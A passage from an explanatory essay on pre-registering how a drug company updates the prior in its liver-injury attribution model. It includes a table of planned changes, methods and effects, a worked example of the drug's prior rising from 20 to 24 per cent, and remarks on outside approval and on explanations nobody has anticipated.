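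This moves the choice back to a time when the developer can't know which change will suit it. The liver-injury company could register a plan such as this:

| Part of the plan | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Changes | Every January, add the drugs whose cases investigators resolved during the year, and recalculate the shares of the three explanations |
| Methods | Apply the registered rules for including trials. Commit to the new version, then let an auditor draw new test cases. Keep the old version if the new one scores worse |
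| Effects | Run both versions on 200 published questions and list every answer that moves by more than five percentage points |

Suppose investigators resolve ten more cases in the first year and attribute four to the drug, four to the illness and two to another medicine. The prior for the drug rises from 8 in 40 to 12 in 50, or from 20 to 24 per cent, and the answer rises from 48 to 54 per cent. The company has no decision to make about this update, even if it dislikes the result. If it wanted to drop the trials from before 2000, it would have to apply for a change outside the plan and explain why.

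A plan to "improve the prior as new evidence appears" would permit almost anything, just as a vague registration does. An outside body should also have to approve the plan, because a developer could include a change it already expects to need.

No plan can list explanations nobody has thought of. If doctors discovered that a hospital infection had caused many of the injuries, the company would have to add a fourth explanation, and its old prior would not help it decide how probable that explanation was. The change would need a new registration and an outside review. Until later cases had tested the new version, customers should see the answers from both the old and new versions.
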